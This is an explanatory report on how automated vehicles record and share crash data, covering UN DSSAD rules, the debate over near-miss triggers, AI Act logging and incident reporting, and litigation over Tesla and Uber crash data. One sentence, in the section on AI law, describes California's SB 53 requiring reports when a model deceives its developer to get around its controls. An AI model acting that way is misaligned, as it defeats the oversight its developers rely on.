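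It is less clear how well the annex suits newer "end-to-end" driving software, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to steer. In October 2026 Japan warned the working group that such systems make it hard to find the root cause of an accident, because their decisions are difficult to inspect or reproduce (GlobalAutoRegs). An end-to-end model might not produce a separate list of detected objects, in which case the images could be the most useful data the DSSAD holds.

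The United States took part in the negotiations and helped chair the group that wrote the recording rules, but it has not turned them into American law. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The update may include chapters on data capture and reporting, and NHTSA is taking comments until July 2027. IEEE 1616.1, a private standard published in 2023, specifies a DSSAD for Levels 3 to 5, but it is not binding unless a regulator adopts it.

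### The dispute over near misses

A DSSAD that saves detailed data only around collisions and fallbacks will miss cases where a car nearly hit someone and carried on. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so recording them could reveal dangerous software behavior before it hurts anyone. In January 2025, Britain raised the idea of recording near misses. The European Commission then proposed using time to collision (TTC) to trigger the recording.

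TTC is the time left before two road users would collide if neither changed speed. For one car following another, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, divides the gap by the closing speed. A robotaxi traveling at 15 meters per second, 10 meters behind a car traveling at 10 meters per second, has a TTC of 10 ÷ 5 = 2 seconds. For a crossing path, the regulation divides the robotaxi's distance from the other party's line of movement by the robotaxi's speed. If a pedestrian is crossing 12 meters ahead of a robotaxi traveling at 10 meters per second, the TTC is 1.2 seconds, however fast the pedestrian is walking. A trigger set at 1.5 seconds would save data from the pedestrian case, even if the pedestrian was about to step clear, but not from the car-following case.

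The argument intensified in late 2025. On October 31, the carmakers' international association, OICA, and the European suppliers' association, CLEPA, objected in a joint paper. The Commission responded on November 5 with a proposal to define and apply the trigger, and SAE commented on the thresholds three weeks later. On December 2, the Commission submitted two more versions, one of which used "Euclidean" TTC, which is based on straight-line distance (GlobalAutoRegs).

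In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), the industry groups OICA and CLEPA argued that a related trigger, sudden deceleration, is too sensitive for data that a truck must store for several months. Trucks brake hard for many reasons, and each recording takes up memory that a real crash might need. TTC has the same problem, and the Commission's own later research suggests that it is serious. In October 2026 the Commission presented tests of several warning measures on data from a large American driving study with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, TTC scored 0.832 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883. TTC's score means that it ranks a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 83 percent of the time. That is useful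 for comparing fleets, but normal driving is so much more common than danger that a recorder relying on TTC could fill up with harmless moments.

Better thresholds would not fix another problem, which is that the car calculates TTC from what its own sensors detect. If they miss a cyclist, the car has no TTC to calculate and the trigger does not fire, even though this is one of the cases where a recording would be most valuable.

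WP.29 adopted the regulation without settling whether near misses should be recorded. In March 2026 the recording group was still asking what counts as a near miss and how recording one would improve safety, and it moved the subject to a second phase of work. NHTSA rejected near-miss reporting two months later for a similar reason. A new UN group will take over the DSSAD rules at a meeting in The Hague that starts on December 7, 2026. Draft amendments are due by January 2029.

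### What AI law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Unlike Regulation 157, Article 12 doesn't list the events to be recorded, except for remote biometric identification systems. Authorities can demand the logs, but the Act requires no equivalent of the diagnostic port. The Act leaves cars largely to vehicle law.

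These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, depends on the same high-risk category, so it should have little effect before then. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the largest AI models, has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires incident reports but not logs.

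| | US crash order | AI Act, Article 73 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Notice of a crash with automation in use | Serious harm with an established or reasonably likely link to the system | Discovery of a critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 5 days, or monthly for lesser ADS crashes | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread violations or critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
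| Recipient | NHTSA | National market surveillance authority | California Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority |
| Public access | Individual reports, partly redacted | No duty to publish reports | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |

The causal test in Article 73 gives a company more room for judgment than the crash order, which requires a report even if the software was not at fault. SB 53 goes further than the car rules in one respect. It requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This applies even if no one was hurt, so it is close to near-miss reporting.

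Neither law prescribes a recorder. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, argues that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. It would continuously save sensor data and relevant parts of the machine's internal state, so that investigators could work out why the machine acted as it did. A provider could build such a recorder to satisfy Article 12, but a much less detailed log might also comply.

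## Disputes over access to Tesla and Uber crash data

The main US law on who may read a car's crash data is the Driver Privacy Act, part of the FAST Act of 2015. It makes the data in an EDR the property of the car's owner or, for a leased car, the lessee. Under the U.S. Senate's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015), the bill behind the law, anyone else may read the data only if one of five exceptions applies:

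- a court or administrative authority authorizes it
- the owner or lessee consents, which can mean agreeing to a subscription that describes how the company will retrieve and use the data
- the NTSB or NHTSA retrieves the data for an investigation and doesn't disclose who the owner is
- someone needs the data to decide whether a crash calls for medical help, or to provide that help
- researchers use the data to study traffic safety, without identifying the owner or the vehicle

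The Act protects drivers against other people reading their recorders. It doesn't oblige a manufacturer to hand data over or decode it.

It also applies only to EDRs as Part 563 defines them, and that definition excludes audio and video. In the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015), its report on the bill, the committee expected the EDR to be "discrete from any devices and functions used for the operation" of autonomous vehicles. So the Act probably reaches very little of what an automated car stores:

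| Data | Does the Act cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and braking file in the airbag module | Yes | This is the EDR that Part 563 describes |
| A copy of that file on the manufacturer's servers | Partly | The limits on access cover data an EDR has "transmitted," but the ownership clause covers only data it has "retained" |
| Camera video in the driver-assistance computer | No | The definition excludes video |
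| Driver-monitoring or object-detection logs in other modules | Probably not | The committee expected the EDR to be separate from such devices |

Another module that logs speed before a crash could arguably count as an EDR, since the definition covers any "function" that does so. Even then, a pedestrian hit by the car would gain no rights under the Act, because the data would belong to the car's owner. In practice, access to most automation data depends on contracts, court orders and the manufacturer's cooperation.

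### Mountain View and the NTSB's party system

On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X with Autopilot engaged hit a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver, Walter Huang, died. The NTSB made Tesla a "party" to its investigation. A party provides technical staff to help the investigators and agrees not to publish investigative information without the NTSB's approval. This arrangement is useful when the manufacturer understands the evidence better than anyone else.

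A week after the crash, Tesla published some of the evidence anyway, saying that Autopilot had been on and that the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel for six seconds before impact. An NTSB spokesman said the agency was unhappy about the release. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied on Twitter that Tesla releases critical crash data "immediately & always will," and that doing otherwise would be unsafe (Fortune, 2018).

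The NTSB (2018) gave its account in a letter to Musk from its chairman, Robert Sumwalt. Sumwalt explained the party rules to Musk by phone on April 6, and Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party. Around April 10, Tesla issued another statement, which blamed the crash on Huang's inattention. Sumwalt called the statement incomplete and speculative, and told Musk on April 11 that the board had revoked Tesla's party status.

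Tesla said it had chosen to leave the investigation because the NTSB wouldn't let it release information to the public, according to Automotive Fleet. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported on April 12 that Tesla had withdrawn to pre-empt its removal. The dates in Sumwalt's letter support the NTSB's version, though Tesla may well have wanted to leave by then.

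Musk had a point about urgent safety information, since an NTSB investigation can take more than a year. But Tesla's statements mostly described what the driver had failed to do and didn't warn other owners about a hazard. Outsiders couldn't check the statements because they had no access to the logs.

The episode changed little, since Tesla lost its place in only one investigation and the NTSB kept working with it on a crash near Culver City and a battery fire near Lake Forest, both in California. The board's sanction for breaking the party agreement is to exclude the company, but investigators then lose its technical help.

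### What Uber's logs showed in Tempe

Five days before the Mountain View crash, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental ADS, which was driving while a human operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the road was dry and had working street lights.

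The logs contained the kind of evidence that investigators later lacked in San Antonio. Smart Cities Dive, citing the NTSB's findings, reported that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and so could not predict her path. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path. By then it was too late to brake safely, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for jaywalkers. An EDR would have shown that the car failed to brake in time, but not that its sensors had detected Herzberg and its software had failed to predict her path.

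A police department can buy a tool to read an EDR, but the NTSB could not buy one for these logs. The software was proprietary and still in development, so the investigators presumably needed Uber's engineers to explain at least some of the entries. Uber also told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB had to rely on Uber for this claim. An independent test would have required running the new software on the recorded sensor data.

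None of this suggests that Uber hid anything. The logs were damaging to the company, and the NTSB published its technical findings in its 16-page *Vehicle Automation Report*. Dividing the blame was harder. Tempe police determined that the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television show. Uber's system relied on an attentive operator to intervene, and Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one. The company made extensive changes to its system after the investigation.

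### The missing snapshot from Key Largo

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it, ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer normally packs camera video and other data into one file, called a collision snapshot, and sends it to the company. Tesla's servers unpack the file and index its contents by computer ID and trip ID. Tesla can then produce an "augmented video" showing what the software detected and planned. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes this process and the long search for the Key Largo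 file.

The car uploaded its snapshot within about three minutes of the crash, according to Electrek (2025). Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers confirmed receipt and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard in Teslas. After that, anyone who wanted the file had to get it from Tesla or recover deleted data from the car.

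About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's media computer and Autopilot computer to a Tesla service center. A technician copied data from the media computer and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. In May 2023 the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and an augmented video. Tesla found forward-camera footage and some diagnostic logs but no snapshot, and it maintained that the car had never sent a complete one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol.

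They hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking data from wrecked Teslas. Tesla suggested powering on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. He objected because an automatic update might destroy the deleted file, so he worked from a forensic copy instead. Within minutes he found the snapshot data and a record that Tesla had received it.

Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along. It said that its staff had searched the index under both IDs, found nothing and reasonably concluded that the car had not sent the file. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. He told the jury that the data helped Tesla's defense, so the company would never have hidden it.

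The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had misled the police and tried to destroy both copies. They asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to enter judgment in their favor, or at least to treat the alleged defect as proven. In April 2025 Bloom refused both requests. She was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information or deliberately attempted to destroy evidence." She found that Tesla had negligently failed to locate and produce the data on time, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analyzing the snapshot. The trial was still three months away, so the plaintiffs' experts had time to use the snapshot.

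Electrek's account of years of "deception and misdirection" therefore goes further than the court did. Some evidence supports the plaintiffs. An Autopilot software engineer and manager testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy, but that doesn't show who did it or why.

In a different Tesla case, a Florida judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" toward two orders to produce evidence (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of material four days before the hearing. The finding is a reason to treat Tesla's assurances with caution, but it isn't evidence about the Key Largo snapshot.

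Tesla says it searched in good faith and missed a file on its own servers. Even if that is true, a court or police department that relies on a company's search may never learn that a file exists. The plaintiffs recovered this file only because the police had kept the computers for five years, nothing had overwritten the deleted data, and the plaintiffs found someone who knew how to read it. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today because Tesla has tightened access.

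### What the jury decided

The video that the hacker made from the recovered data showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path through the parked SUV. At 62 mph, those distances correspond to 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Smith argued that the video showed McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that it showed the car failing to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both could be right, because an attentive driver could have seen the signs and reflectors at the end of the road well before the car registered the SUV, and the car could still have given a warning.

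But the jury also had to decide whether Tesla's design was defective, and much of that argument did not depend on the snapshot, which mattered most to the arguments about braking and warnings. The plaintiffs said that Autopilot should have refused to operate on that road, monitored the driver more closely and braked for obstacles outside its lane. Evidence on monitoring came from McGee's driving history. Autopilot shut off when a driver ignored repeated warnings, which Tesla calls a "strikeout," but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

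In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee, who had already settled, 67 percent. It set Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. With $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $200 million in punitive damages, Tesla's total was about $243 million.

In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) called the evidence about its data handling a "sideshow" that had encouraged jurors to see "consciousness of guilt." But Tesla also said Bloom had ruled that this conduct could not justify punitive damages, because it happened after the crash and did not cause the injuries. The dispute may still have influenced the jurors, and a person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it probably had a "significant impact." The jury made no specific findings about Tesla's culpability (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), so the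 effect cannot be measured.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), and two outside briefs urged reversal in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that Florida law rules out punitive damages here, or at least caps them. Tesla puts the cap at three times the compensatory damages it owes, which would reduce the $200 million punitive award to about $128 million. These arguments concern product liability and punitive damages, so Bloom's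 finding of negligence over the snapshot would stand even if Tesla won on them.

### Redacted crash narratives

Few crashes reach a jury, so the public usually has to rely on the reports that companies file under the Standing General Order. Tesla withholds all three fields that the order lets companies claim as confidential, including the narrative. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had redacted 99.9 percent of its narratives. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none of theirs.

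Lambert's outlet, Electrek, has been matching the redacted reports to fatal crashes in the local news. The public entries still give the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). For example, a crash in Florida at 9:25 p.m. in early October should be listed at about 01:25 UTC. If the place, vehicle and fatal outcome also agree, the match is probably right.

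Two of the matches involve Teslas that had stopped in freeway lanes in October 2025, one near Orlando, Florida, and the other in Mesa, Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) says that Tesla's reports listed driver assistance as "verified" engaged and the speed as zero. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches in November 2026.

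The matches show that the system was engaged during each crash or at some point in the 30 seconds before it, but not that it caused the crash. In the two freeway cases, the software might have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or it might have stopped the car because the driver was no longer responding. With a narrative, a reader could tell a dangerous fault from a safety feature that left the car in a dangerous place.

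Tesla defended its redactions in court in 2025, after The Washington Post sued for the withheld information, arguing that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performed. Tesla has also sought secrecy abroad. The Dutch vehicle authority approved its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system in April 2026 and sealed the safety review as a commercial secret at Tesla's request, according to Popa.

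Consumer Reports (2026) accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that the facts of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential." It also wants any company that can receive data from its cars to be required to identify and report crashes, even if it doesn't currently use the data that way.

Tesla's argument is strongest for withholding the software version, which would help a rival compare releases but would also help the public find out whether an update had made the cars more dangerous. The case for withholding the whole narrative is much weaker, since a description of who hit whom reveals little and four large competitors publish theirs. NHTSA could require companies to publish that description and let them redact only specific technical details. Some narratives would still be misleading, as Cruise's was, but victims, witnesses and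 police could read them and point out what was missing.
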